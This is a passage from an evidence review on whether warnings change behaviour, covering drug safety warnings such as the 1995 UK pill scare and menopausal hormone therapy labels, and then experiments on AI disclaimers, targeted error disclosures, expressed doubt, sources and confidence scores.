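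Switching to pioglitazone looked safe at first because its users had fewer hospital admissions for heart attacks than rosiglitazone users. Australia also did not yet subsidise some of the newer drugs that doctors elsewhere could choose. Warnings about bladder cancer in pioglitazone users followed in 2011. Niyomnaitham and colleagues describe the cancer as very rare, at about 3 cases per 1,000 users, so the switch may still have been a good one, but doctors comparing the two drugs in 2007 could not have considered this risk. Rosiglitazone's heart risk later became doubtful too. In 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug after a re-examination of a large trial did not confirm the increase in heart attacks.

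Rawson and Ross Terres (2013) found in *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* that the number of Canadian patients on rosiglitazone fell by 70% between May 2007 and December 2010. It fell by 80% among patients taking the drug alone and by 65% among those taking it with at least two other diabetes treatments. They suggest that the second group had advanced disease and few effective alternatives. Reports of heart problems among users barely changed, from 2.3 to 2.2 a month per 100,000 patients. This does not show whether switching helped, because the reports cover only people still taking rosiglitazone. Doctors file such reports voluntarily, and both researchers worked for GlaxoSmithKline, which made the drug.

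A replacement drug can carry more of the same danger. After the 2004 warning about risperidone and olanzapine, some Scottish dementia patients moved to haloperidol. *Differential risk of death in older residents in nursing homes prescribed specific antipsychotic drugs* (Huybrechts et al., 2012) compared about 75,000 US nursing home residents who had started an antipsychotic. Over six months, those on haloperidol died at about twice the rate of those on risperidone. Doctors may choose haloperidol more often for patients who are already close to death, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, switching from risperidone to haloperidol probably made few patients safer and may have put some in more danger.

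### The 1995 pill warning

On 19 October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned about "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contain the hormones gestodene or desogestrel. New studies suggested that these pills doubled the risk of a blood clot in a vein compared with older pills. *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'* (Mansour and Szarewski, 1999) describes how many doctors received the official letter only after the media had reported the story. The committee advised women to finish their current course and see a doctor, but thousands stopped taking the pill, according to The Independent.

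In the discussion paper *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011) compared conceptions in the five months before and after the October 1995 warning, then subtracted the usual seasonal change, which they took mainly from the previous year. Conceptions rose by 7.4% (confidence interval 4.2% to 10.7%), abortions by 9.5% and births by 6.9%. The same comparison for October 1996 and October 1997, when there was no warning, showed no significant change.

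Conceptions rose most among women under 30, by 8% to 11%, and did not clearly rise among women over 35. Younger women had also been the heaviest users of the third-generation pills covered by the warning. According to the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, 82% of teenage pill users took a third-generation pill before the warning and 11% did afterwards. Births rose most in the poorest areas.

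The Independent cited a report that put the total at 30,000 extra conceptions and 10,000 extra abortions. The UK's Office for National Statistics also links increases in conceptions to earlier pill scares in 1976–77, 1983 and 1986.

However, few women seem to have given up the pill for good. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use (1997)* found that the share of users who had no pill prescription six months later was the same as a year earlier. Most of the change was a switch to older pills. The two findings are compatible, because a woman who stops halfway through a packet and starts another brand weeks later can become pregnant in between. An extra 30,000 pregnancies would also be hard to detect among the millions of British women who took the pill. The researchers recommended that any future warning explain how to change pills without losing protection.

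Pregnancy itself causes blood clots, at a higher rate than any pill, as the British government pointed out in a later statement reported in *Third generation OCs safe health officials say*. The rates look like this:

| | Clots per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Older pills, per year of use | 20 to 23 |
| Third-generation pills, per year of use | 37 to 41 |
| Pregnancy, per pregnancy | about 60 |

The clot rates for the pills come from the Guttmacher Institute, and the rate for pregnancy is one British doctors commonly used. At the pregnancy rate, 30,000 extra pregnancies would cause about 18 clots. If 100,000 women switched from a third-generation pill to an older one without a gap, they would avoid about 17 clots a year. Far more than 100,000 women probably switched, so the warning may well have prevented more clots than it caused.

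This depends on whether third-generation pills really are more dangerous. Del Bono and colleagues write that later evidence disproved the difference, but the Guttmacher figures show a difference both before and after the warning, although they are not adjusted for age. Even if the difference is real, counting clots misses most of the warning's harm, which was to women who had an abortion or a child they had not planned. The committee could have prevented some of those pregnancies by making sure that doctors had the advice before the newspapers did.

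### A warning that largely worked

Epoetin and darbepoetin make the body produce more red blood cells. Cancer doctors used these drugs, called erythropoiesis-stimulating agents, to treat anaemia caused by chemotherapy, and early trials found that they reduced blood transfusions by 36%. Later analyses of combined trials found that 7.5% of patients on the drugs had blood clots, compared with 4.9% of other patients, and that death rates were about 10% to 17% higher among those on the drugs. In 2007 the FDA added a boxed warning that limited their use in cancer to patients whose chemotherapy was not meant to cure them. In 2010 it introduced a programme that required doctors to tell cancer patients about the risks and get their consent.

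*End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that among veterans with cancer and anaemia, the share who received epoetin fell from 22% to 1% between 2005 and 2012, and the share who received darbepoetin fell from 11% to 1%. Doctors who still used the drugs began treatment at a more severe stage of anaemia. After 2010 they started when red cells made up 21% of a patient's blood on average, compared with 30% before.

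Several conditions helped this warning work. The evidence of harm came from randomised trials, and the FDA specified which patients could still have the drugs. Doctors could give a transfusion instead, or accept a somewhat lower red cell count, so few patients had to go without treatment for a dangerous condition. Money probably mattered too. The federal agency for Medicare and Medicaid changed its payment rules for the drugs immediately after the boxed warning, and doctors in the veterans' service, unlike many in private practice, earned nothing extra by giving them.

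The warning explains only part of the decline, because use was already falling before 2007. The statistical model estimates an immediate drop of 4.3 percentage points for epoetin and 3.1 for darbepoetin at the time of the warning. Hoque and colleagues found no measurable reduction in clots or deaths. But if the trial figures apply, a 21-point fall in epoetin use would reduce the share of patients with a clot by only about half a percentage point, which other changes in cancer care could easily hide. The case for a net benefit therefore rests on the trials and the evidence that doctors changed their practice. In 2017 the FDA ended the consent programme because it judged that doctors were using the drugs appropriately.

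### When a warning is wrong or out of date

If a warning is false, people who stop taking the drug lose any benefit it gave them and avoid no harm. Varenicline's warning came close to this. In June 2016, a randomised trial of smokers with and without psychiatric disorders found no significant increase in psychiatric side effects with the drug compared with nicotine patches or a placebo. The FDA removed the boxed warning that December, seven and a half years after adding it.

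Varenicline use recovered slowly. The number of veterans taking it rose by 42.7% in the year after the trial, but at the end of 2018 only 18,909 were taking it each quarter, 42% below the 2008 peak. Medicaid prescriptions had already passed their old peak when the trial came out, and they reached a new high in 2018. But these totals exaggerate the recovery, because Medicaid covered many more people after it expanded in 2014.

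The boxed warnings on menopausal hormone therapy lasted much longer. In the 1990s more than one in four US women took estrogen, alone or with another hormone, partly because doctors hoped it would prevent heart disease (OPB, *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*, 2025). In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of more than 26,000 women, linked hormone pills to strokes, blood clots and breast cancer. The FDA put boxed warnings on all estrogen drugs, and prescriptions fell steeply at every age. Use among postmenopausal women dropped from about 27% in 1999 to under 5% in 2020 (Bartelt, Edwards and colleagues, *Hormone Therapy Use Nearly Doubled Since 2017*, 2026).

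The trial's findings were less relevant to many of the women who gave up treatment, because most participants were well past menopause and later analyses suggested lower risks for women who started in their early fifties. At a conference in November 2026, researchers reported that hormone therapy had not raised the risk of heart attack, stroke, blood clots or death among women aged 45 to 59 (Swain, 2026, *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk*). Younger women who avoided the drugs because of the boxed warning may have put up with hot flushes and poor sleep to avoid a very small risk.

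In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove the statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warnings. Its leaders explained the decision in *Updated Labeling for Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (Makary, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) and noted that information about these risks would stay elsewhere in the package insert. Products that contain only estrogen and act on the whole body keep a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining, according to The Medical Letter. The new labels also include advice that women consider starting treatment before age 60 or within ten years of menopause.

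Prescribing has risen since then, but it was already rising fast. Bartelt and colleagues measured use each month among women seen in US outpatient clinics. Because use dips every January, a comparison with the same month a year earlier is the fairest test:

| Month | Women using hormone therapy | Growth over the same month a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2.85% | 20% |
| July 2025 | 3.10% | 24% |
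| October 2025 | 3.36% | 25% |
| February 2026 | 3.46% | 31% |
| April 2026 | 3.57% | 25% |

Growth sped up for a few months after the announcement, then returned to its October rate. The announcement may have led some women to start treatment earlier, but most of the recovery began without it. Truveta's *Estrogen based hormone replacement therapy* reports a 19.1% rise in estrogen prescribing between July 2025 and February 2026, but that period includes four months before the announcement.

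Records from the Johns Hopkins health system show the same pattern. Hormone therapy orders rose from 35 to 50 per 1,000 patients during 2025 and reached 61 in early 2026 (Sarnak, 2026, *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends in menopause hormone therapy*). Sarnak attributes part of the rise to media coverage of menopause, which prompted patients to ask for treatment and doctors to learn about it. The printed labels changed too slowly to explain much of the rise. The FDA approved the first six new labels in February 2026 (Urology Times, 2026) and was still approving others at the end of October (EconoTimes, 2026, *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches*).

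Removing a warning can also encourage use among people who are at real risk. Researchers from the Women's Health Initiative still recommend the lowest dose for the shortest time, and point out that no large randomised trial has tested patches or vaginal products. Use of patches and gels is growing fastest in Bartelt and colleagues' data. So far, most of the growth has been among women near the age of menopause. In the year to April 2026, use grew by 40% among women aged 45 to 54 and by 13% among those aged 65 to 79.

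## Do general warnings that an AI can be wrong change what people do?

A general disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" asks people to keep using the system but be careful with it. The nearest equivalent in medicine is advice to monitor patients, which did little to increase monitoring. AI disclaimers have a similar record. In some experiments, people who saw one followed wrong advice less often, while in others it made no detectable difference. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed this research in June 2026 and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they compared, although such warnings are among the easiest for an organisation to adopt.

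### Law questions and jars of beans

The most informative test is the GPT-4o experiment by Bo and colleagues, because participants were equally likely to get good and bad advice. About 100 of the 400 participants saw advice ending with a fixed sentence that reminded them to verify the advice and adapt it to their problem, because the chatbot might not know the full context. Another 100 or so saw the same advice without that sentence. The d′ and c values below follow from the published rates. For the bean jars, participants count as following the advice if their answer moved more than halfway towards it.

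| Task and group | Helpful advice followed | Harmful advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law questions, no disclaimer | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Law questions, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Bean jars, no disclaimer | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Bean jars, disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |

On the law questions, people who saw the disclaimer became better at telling good advice from bad (d′), and their overall willingness to follow advice hardly changed. On the bean jars, they followed slightly less advice, whether good or bad, and were no better at telling one from the other. Stricter and looser definitions of following the advice gave somewhat larger gains in d′ for the jars, but the appropriate reliance ratio did not change significantly under any definition.

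The statistical evidence for the law result is weak. The increase in following helpful advice could easily be chance (p = 0.2), the fall in following harmful advice is borderline (p = 0.05), and only the ratio of the two passes the usual significance test (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues made 36 such comparisons and, as planned in advance, did not correct for the number of tests. Three interventions were tested on the ratio for law questions, and a standard correction for those three alone would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017. Only about 64 answers in each group involved helpful advice, so a rise of five percentage points is about three answers. The two groups' final scores on the law questions did not differ significantly.

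The disclaimer told participants to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. Any improvement must therefore have come from rereading the question and thinking again. The disclaimer may also have helped people match their confidence to the quality of the advice. On the law questions, their confidence rose less after they followed harmful advice than after they followed helpful advice (p = 0.04), a difference found in no other group.

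An older classroom experiment, reported in *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), also found signs of a benefit. In spring 2024, the researchers gave 199 students on a Canadian database course a tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, they instructed the model to end every reply with a reminder of its limitations. The students answered a hard question alone and then revised their answers with the tutor's help, which was often misleading. Those who saw the reminders lost an average of 0.05 marks out of 1, while the others lost 0.14 (p = 0.06).

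So much of the tutor's advice on this question was bad that a student who ignored all of it would also have lost fewer marks. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the disclaimer led to calibrated or collapsed reliance. Students who saw the disclaimer wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22 (p = 0.03). The researchers suggest the disclaimer may have prompted them to explain their questions more carefully.

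### Two tests of ChatGPT's own wording

Two teams tested the warning that ChatGPT has shown its users: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Neither found that it changed people's answers.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases with two possible diagnoses each. After choosing one, students received feedback attributed to ChatGPT that supported the other, with or without the warning. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

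The trial could have missed a substantial effect, because its confidence interval is compatible with warned students changing their diagnosis anywhere from about 8% to 32% of the time. The researchers also wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so the advice was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The trial therefore measured how much the students used the advice, but not how well they used it.

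The students did not use ChatGPT's advice much. On a scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it completely, they averaged 0.15, half the average in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT already had so little credibility with these students that a warning could hardly reduce it further.

The other test used a one-sided article, written by ChatGPT 3.5, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) showed it to most of their 603 American participants. People who read it agreed more with its claims than people who read an unrelated article. Adding ChatGPT's line after the article did not reduce agreement (p = 0.64). The data were almost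 six times as likely if the line had no effect as if it had one, which is better evidence of no effect than the medical trial provides. However, the study measured agreement with an argument, and people may be more careful when they have to act on one.

A longer warning also failed to reduce the article's influence. Some participants read 174 words about how AI systems pick up human biases and invent facts before they read the article. The warning did lower their trust in AI-generated information. A second experiment with 620 people used a more detailed warning. This also lowered trust, but it is unclear whether it reduced agreement with the article (p = 0.07).

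In the second experiment, Spearing and colleagues also tested a correction that people read after the article. It called some of the arguments misleading and summarised criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced agreement (p = 0.008), and together with the warning it brought agreement close to that of people who had never read the misleading arguments. But writing a correction requires knowing that a particular text is wrong, and a developer who knew that about a chatbot's answer could fix the answer instead.

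### When the right answer is on the screen

A warning might work better when people can easily see the AI's mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to imagine they were clinicians and classify tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same mix of 60% one colour and 40% the other. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its bias.

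In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. The 20% message is slightly more specific than a general disclaimer because it gives an error rate, but it does not identify which samples the AI is likely to get wrong. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. The table gives the share of errors on the mix of colours that the AI got wrong.

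| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no message | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made fewer than half as many errors as people who read no message. They did about as well as everyone else on the samples where the AI was right, so the message seems to have made them more selective. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy. However, the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly, and earlier experiments by Kim and Song found no difference between the two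 framings.

The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, which used the same wording and a very similar task, it had no significant effect while the AI was on. Across both experiments, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. In the third experiment, people without an AI made errors on only 4% of these samples, so even warned participants would have done far better on them without assistance.

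Vicente and Matute argue that the warning in the third experiment still gave some protection after the AI was turned off, because only the unwarned group then did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

### Doubt, checking and reliance

Doubting an AI's answer, checking it and relying on it are separate steps. Blanchard and colleagues classified 18 studies by which of these steps they covered. All 18 covered reliance, but only six covered checking and only two covered doubt. The experiments with law questions, medical students and the economics article covered only reliance.

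Some of their results are still relevant to the other two steps. The long warnings about AI lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but did not clearly reduce the article's influence, so people who doubt AI in general may not doubt the particular text they are reading. In the medical trial, students who kept their diagnosis were somewhat more likely to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT if they had seen the warning (60% against 51%, p = 0.059). They may have thought harder about the advice, even though they did not use it differently.

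After the task, Vicente and Matute asked participants whether they had noticed any errors by the AI. In the second experiment, 93% of the warned group and 82% of the unwarned group said they had, and the warned group made far fewer errors themselves. In the third, the figures were 85% and 81%, and the groups' own error rates were also close. This fits the idea that a warning works by helping people notice the AI's errors. But rejecting more wrong recommendations may instead have made people more likely to report noticing them.

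Most people in the unwarned groups also reported noticing errors, yet they still got about a third of the affected samples wrong. They knew the AI could make mistakes but did not consistently apply that knowledge to those samples.

Blanchard and colleagues also reviewed measures that help people check answers more directly. When an answer cited its sources or visibly contradicted itself, people relied less on wrong answers. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail also looked more promising than general warnings, though few studies had tested them.

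### Why do the results differ?

One possible reason is that people can reject a wrong answer for the right reason only if they can find the error. Spearing and colleagues suggest that their readers did not know enough economics to see what was wrong with the article. The disclaimer had its clearest benefit on law questions, where people could compare the advice with the text in front of them. They could not check advice about the number of beans in a jar this way, because some of the beans were hidden. Being able to check is not enough, though. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the right answer was visible on the screen, and warned participants still made errors on 32% of the samples that the AI got wrong. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on comparing different tasks, because none of these teams tested the same warning with both easy-to-check and hard-to-check answers.

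Checking also takes effort, and some people do not think it is their job. In the classroom experiment, students asked for citations and links to course material to verify the tutor's answers. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's responsibility. The benefit of citations suggests that people check more when it is easier, but the evidence is indirect because none of the experiments varied how much effort checking took while keeping the disclaimer the same.

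In a survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents disliked vague statements that AI can make mistakes and preferred wording that encouraged them to verify the results. But the wording they prefer may not change what they do. ChatGPT's warning already includes advice to check important information, and neither team that tested it found an effect.

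A disclaimer may also fail because people already know what it says. Most respondents to the survey, many of them regular users, already knew that AI makes mistakes. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but still followed many of its wrong recommendations. By contrast, the 2004 letter about antipsychotics and strokes gave British doctors new information, and prescribing fell sharply. The evidence that many people already know AI can be wrong is fairly good, but it is still a guess that this is why disclaimers fail, because the medical trial is the only one of these experiments whose authors attribute their result to low initial credibility.

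### Do people stop noticing the disclaimer?

People may pay less attention to a notice each time they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. The best evidence comes from computer security. According to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), people responded less to a security warning the second time they saw it, and their response kept weakening with each repetition. Attention recovered after a break, and changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline. In another study, 53% of participants clicked through a security warning on a banking site and entered their passwords.

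AI researchers often expect the same from disclaimers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warned that users can become desensitised to them, and the researchers who ran the law-question and classroom experiments thought the effects might fade. But the experiments were too short to test this, since participants answered four questions, diagnosed three cases or read one article. The tutor repeated its disclaimer in every reply, but the researchers compared scores only on the first question.

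Vicente and Matute showed their warning once, at the start of a session of about 14 minutes. In the second experiment, its effect did not change significantly during the session. This is some evidence that the effect of one warning can last through a short task, but the experiment did not test what happens when someone sees the same warning every day for months. The FDA's repeated drug warnings tended to have larger effects, but they are not a good guide to daily exposure because doctors received them as separate messages, sometimes years apart.

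In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a trial that lasted more than a week, paid US participants who already used ChatGPT or Claude installed a browser extension that displayed notices about risks during their own conversations. The researchers could not separate the effect of the notices from other changes between weeks, such as different tasks or participants' growing awareness that they were in a study about chatbot risks. They recommend limiting redundant warnings and call for longer trials to find out whether people keep paying attention after the novelty wears off. Security research makes habituation to AI disclaimers a reasonable prediction, but these studies do not establish how quickly it happens or how much of the disclaimers' effect it removes.

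### Can a disclaimer make an AI seem more honest?

A disclaimer could even increase trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that people take a phrase such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty instead of a reason for caution. Similarly, a salesperson who admits one flaw in a product can seem more believable about everything else. Blanchard and colleagues cite consumer research in which thinking about a seller's tactics made people find the seller more credible when the tactics seemed credible. But they note that nobody has studied whether people see AI disclaimers as credible or manipulative.

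The existing experiments do not support this explanation. If people commonly took disclaimers as a sign of honesty, trust should have risen, but neither the students with the GPT-4 tutor nor the readers of the economics article reported a significant change. In the experiment with law questions and bean jars, people rated the advice most accurate and most helpful when it had no disclaimer or other intervention. These averages could hide some people who trusted the AI more and others who trusted it less. Still, none of these experiments found that people with a disclaimer followed significantly more wrong advice than people without one.

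## Does saying where an AI fails work better than saying that it can fail?

Telling people where an AI fails can help them decide which outputs to doubt, which a general disclaimer doesn't do. In experiments, specific disclosures have improved decisions slightly, but a signal that is wrong about which outputs to doubt leads people to accept more errors.

### What a specific disclosure adds

A targeted disclosure divides the outputs into groups with different error rates, and a case-level disclosure ranks them one by one.

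Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two numbers to judge whether a failure pattern is worth telling people about:

- Coverage = the AI's errors in the group ÷ all its errors
- Error ratio = the AI's errors in the group ÷ its right answers in the group

In the earlier example of 100 disagreements over hotel reviews, the named type of review contained 14 of the AI's 20 errors and 12 of its 80 right answers. A warning about that type therefore has a coverage of 70% and an error ratio of about 1.2. A general disclaimer covers all 20 errors but also all 80 right answers, so its error ratio is 0.25.

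Stringham and colleagues treat a pattern as worth teaching if the error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning the AI is wrong on at least a third of the cases that fit it. At that threshold, people who stop using the AI for those cases do better only if they are right more than two thirds of the time on their own. A warning about such cases is therefore a good reason to check the AI's answer, but often not enough to reject it.

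The disclosure also has to be up to date. Suppose the developer updates the model and its 20 errors are now spread evenly across all types of review, but the old disclosure stays in place. A person who keeps rejecting advice on the named type will get about 64 answers right. The same person got 82 right with an accurate disclosure and 74 with no warning.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) argues that it is often difficult for developers to fix a model's known failures instead of warning people about them. Repairing one failure may make the model start failing somewhere else, and the data needed for a repair can be expensive or hard to find.

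### Three tasks with known weak spots

Cabrera and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of targeted disclosure. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks and used a simulated AI so they could control where it failed. Each person classified 30 items. The AI made one mistake on the 20 ordinary items. The other ten came from two groups, one on which the AI was right only 40% of the time and one on which it was right only 20% of the time.

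A third of the participants worked without the AI, and a third saw its answers. The rest saw its answers and a short description on each of the ten weak items, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

| Task | Groups on which the AI was weak | Result with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | More accurate overall than people without an AI, but no better on the weak groups |
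| Classifying satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No overall difference; people without an AI were already about 90% accurate |
| Identifying birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | More accurate overall than people without an AI, and better on the woodpeckers than people who saw only the AI's answers |

The descriptions did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy in any of the tasks, compared with seeing only the AI's answers. They helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People without an AI could tell the two species apart, but those who saw only the AI's answers often adopted its mistakes. People who also saw the descriptions did about as well as those without an AI.

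In the hotel review task, people knew that the AI was unreliable but not what to do about it. They were told that it was right only 20% of the time on some reviews, yet they did no better on those reviews. Because each review was either genuine or fake, they could have been right 80% of the time by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions were not actionable enough. An instruction to choose the other answer might have worked better, just as drug warnings often work better when they tell prescribers what to do.

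The results of this experiment support only the conclusion that a description helped people correct the AI on one of the six weak groups. Blanchard and colleagues summarise them more broadly, as showing better error checking and more appropriate reliance in all three tasks. Each condition had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed moderate benefits on the other five weak groups.

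### When the signal is wrong

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to directly comparing a general statement about accuracy with a specific one. Its 272 American participants used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI, a conventional prediction model called a random forest, was 80% accurate. Participants practised on ten cases, then judged 40 more for a bonus, and learned after each case whether they had been right.

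One group worked alone, and a second saw only the AI's prediction. A third also read at the start that the AI was right 80% of the time. A fourth saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and a fifth saw the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people, such as 82.5%.

The researchers produced the figure for similar people by training a second model, a decision tree, on the AI's mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups by how often the AI had judged them correctly. It was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the AI would be right, even though the researchers had balanced its training data equally between errors and correct predictions.

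| Group | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups scored significantly higher than people without an AI. They averaged about 33 correct answers out of 40, compared with 31 for people working alone and 32 for the AI by itself. They scored two or three percentage points higher than people who read the AI's overall accuracy, but Behzad and colleagues do not report whether that difference was significant.

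The effect on how often people followed the AI was much larger. By design, four of the AI's eight errors came with a low figure for confidence or for accuracy on similar cases, which was a useful warning, while the other four came with a misleadingly high figure. The next table uses the published regression results to show the odds of following the AI as a multiple of the odds among people who saw only its prediction.

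| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong, low figure | AI wrong, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

People who read the AI's overall accuracy followed it more often overall, as might be expected, since a figure of 80% can reassure people as well as warn them. People who saw a figure for each case were much more selective, following more of the right predictions and fewer of the wrong ones with a low figure.

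But the same people were more likely to accept an error shown with a high figure. Across all eight errors, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and these groups did not follow wrong predictions significantly less often than people who saw only the prediction. Their higher scores came mainly from following the AI more often when it was right. A wrong disclosure can therefore be worse than none, because people act on it. The figure for similar cases seemed slightly less misleading than the confidence score, but the difference was not significant.

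### Doubt in words

A chatbot can also express doubt in words, which many people find easier to understand than a percentage. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced in July 2023, half of which were wrong. They could also follow links or search the web.

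For two groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt. One group saw first-person wording, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", and the other saw impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but it seems…".

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 81% | 64% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 78% | 68% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 75% | 73% |
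| No AI | 58% | 74% |

First-person doubt made people agree with the AI less and get more answers right. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that were not significant, but the two wordings did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. If there is a difference, it may be because people interpret the phrases differently. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI had expressed doubt, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the AI's own limits, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information.

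The researchers randomly chose which answers began with an expression of doubt, so the phrase did not indicate which answers were wrong. The higher accuracy therefore probably came from people checking more. When an answer began with first-person doubt, 34% of people reported doing their own web search, compared with 23% when it did not.

Random doubt helps only if the AI is often wrong. Within the first-person group, doubt raised people's accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when it was right. At those rates, doubt lowers overall accuracy once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal doubt, the gain was 15 percentage points and the loss 12, so the threshold is about 57%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that randomly placed doubt, like a general warning, can start to do harm when a better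 model replaces a weak one.

First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again. They rated their willingness at 2.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for people who saw no doubt. That may be a sensible reaction to a system that is right only half the time.

### Sources and explanations

Doubt is more useful when people can check the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations and links to sources help. In August 2024, they gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers had prepared right and wrong answers with ChatGPT-4o and the search engine Perplexity. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three sources, or with both.

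| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People shown only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Only sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding an explanation removed most of the sources' protection against wrong answers.

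Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked still got only 37% of the answers right, compared with 24% for people who had sources but did not click. The people who clicked may already have been more careful. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, so people may do worse with a chatbot that cites pages that do not exist or do not support its answer.

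Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil, for example, said "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find such contradictions and highlight them. This would be a case-level disclosure that lets people judge the evidence for doubt themselves.

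### Can a model predict its own errors?

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its average accuracy, from discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 75% and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help users decide which answers to check.

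Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The 2026 paper cites a study by Farquhar and colleagues (2024), whose method has the model answer the same question several times and measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. The method's AUROC averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks.

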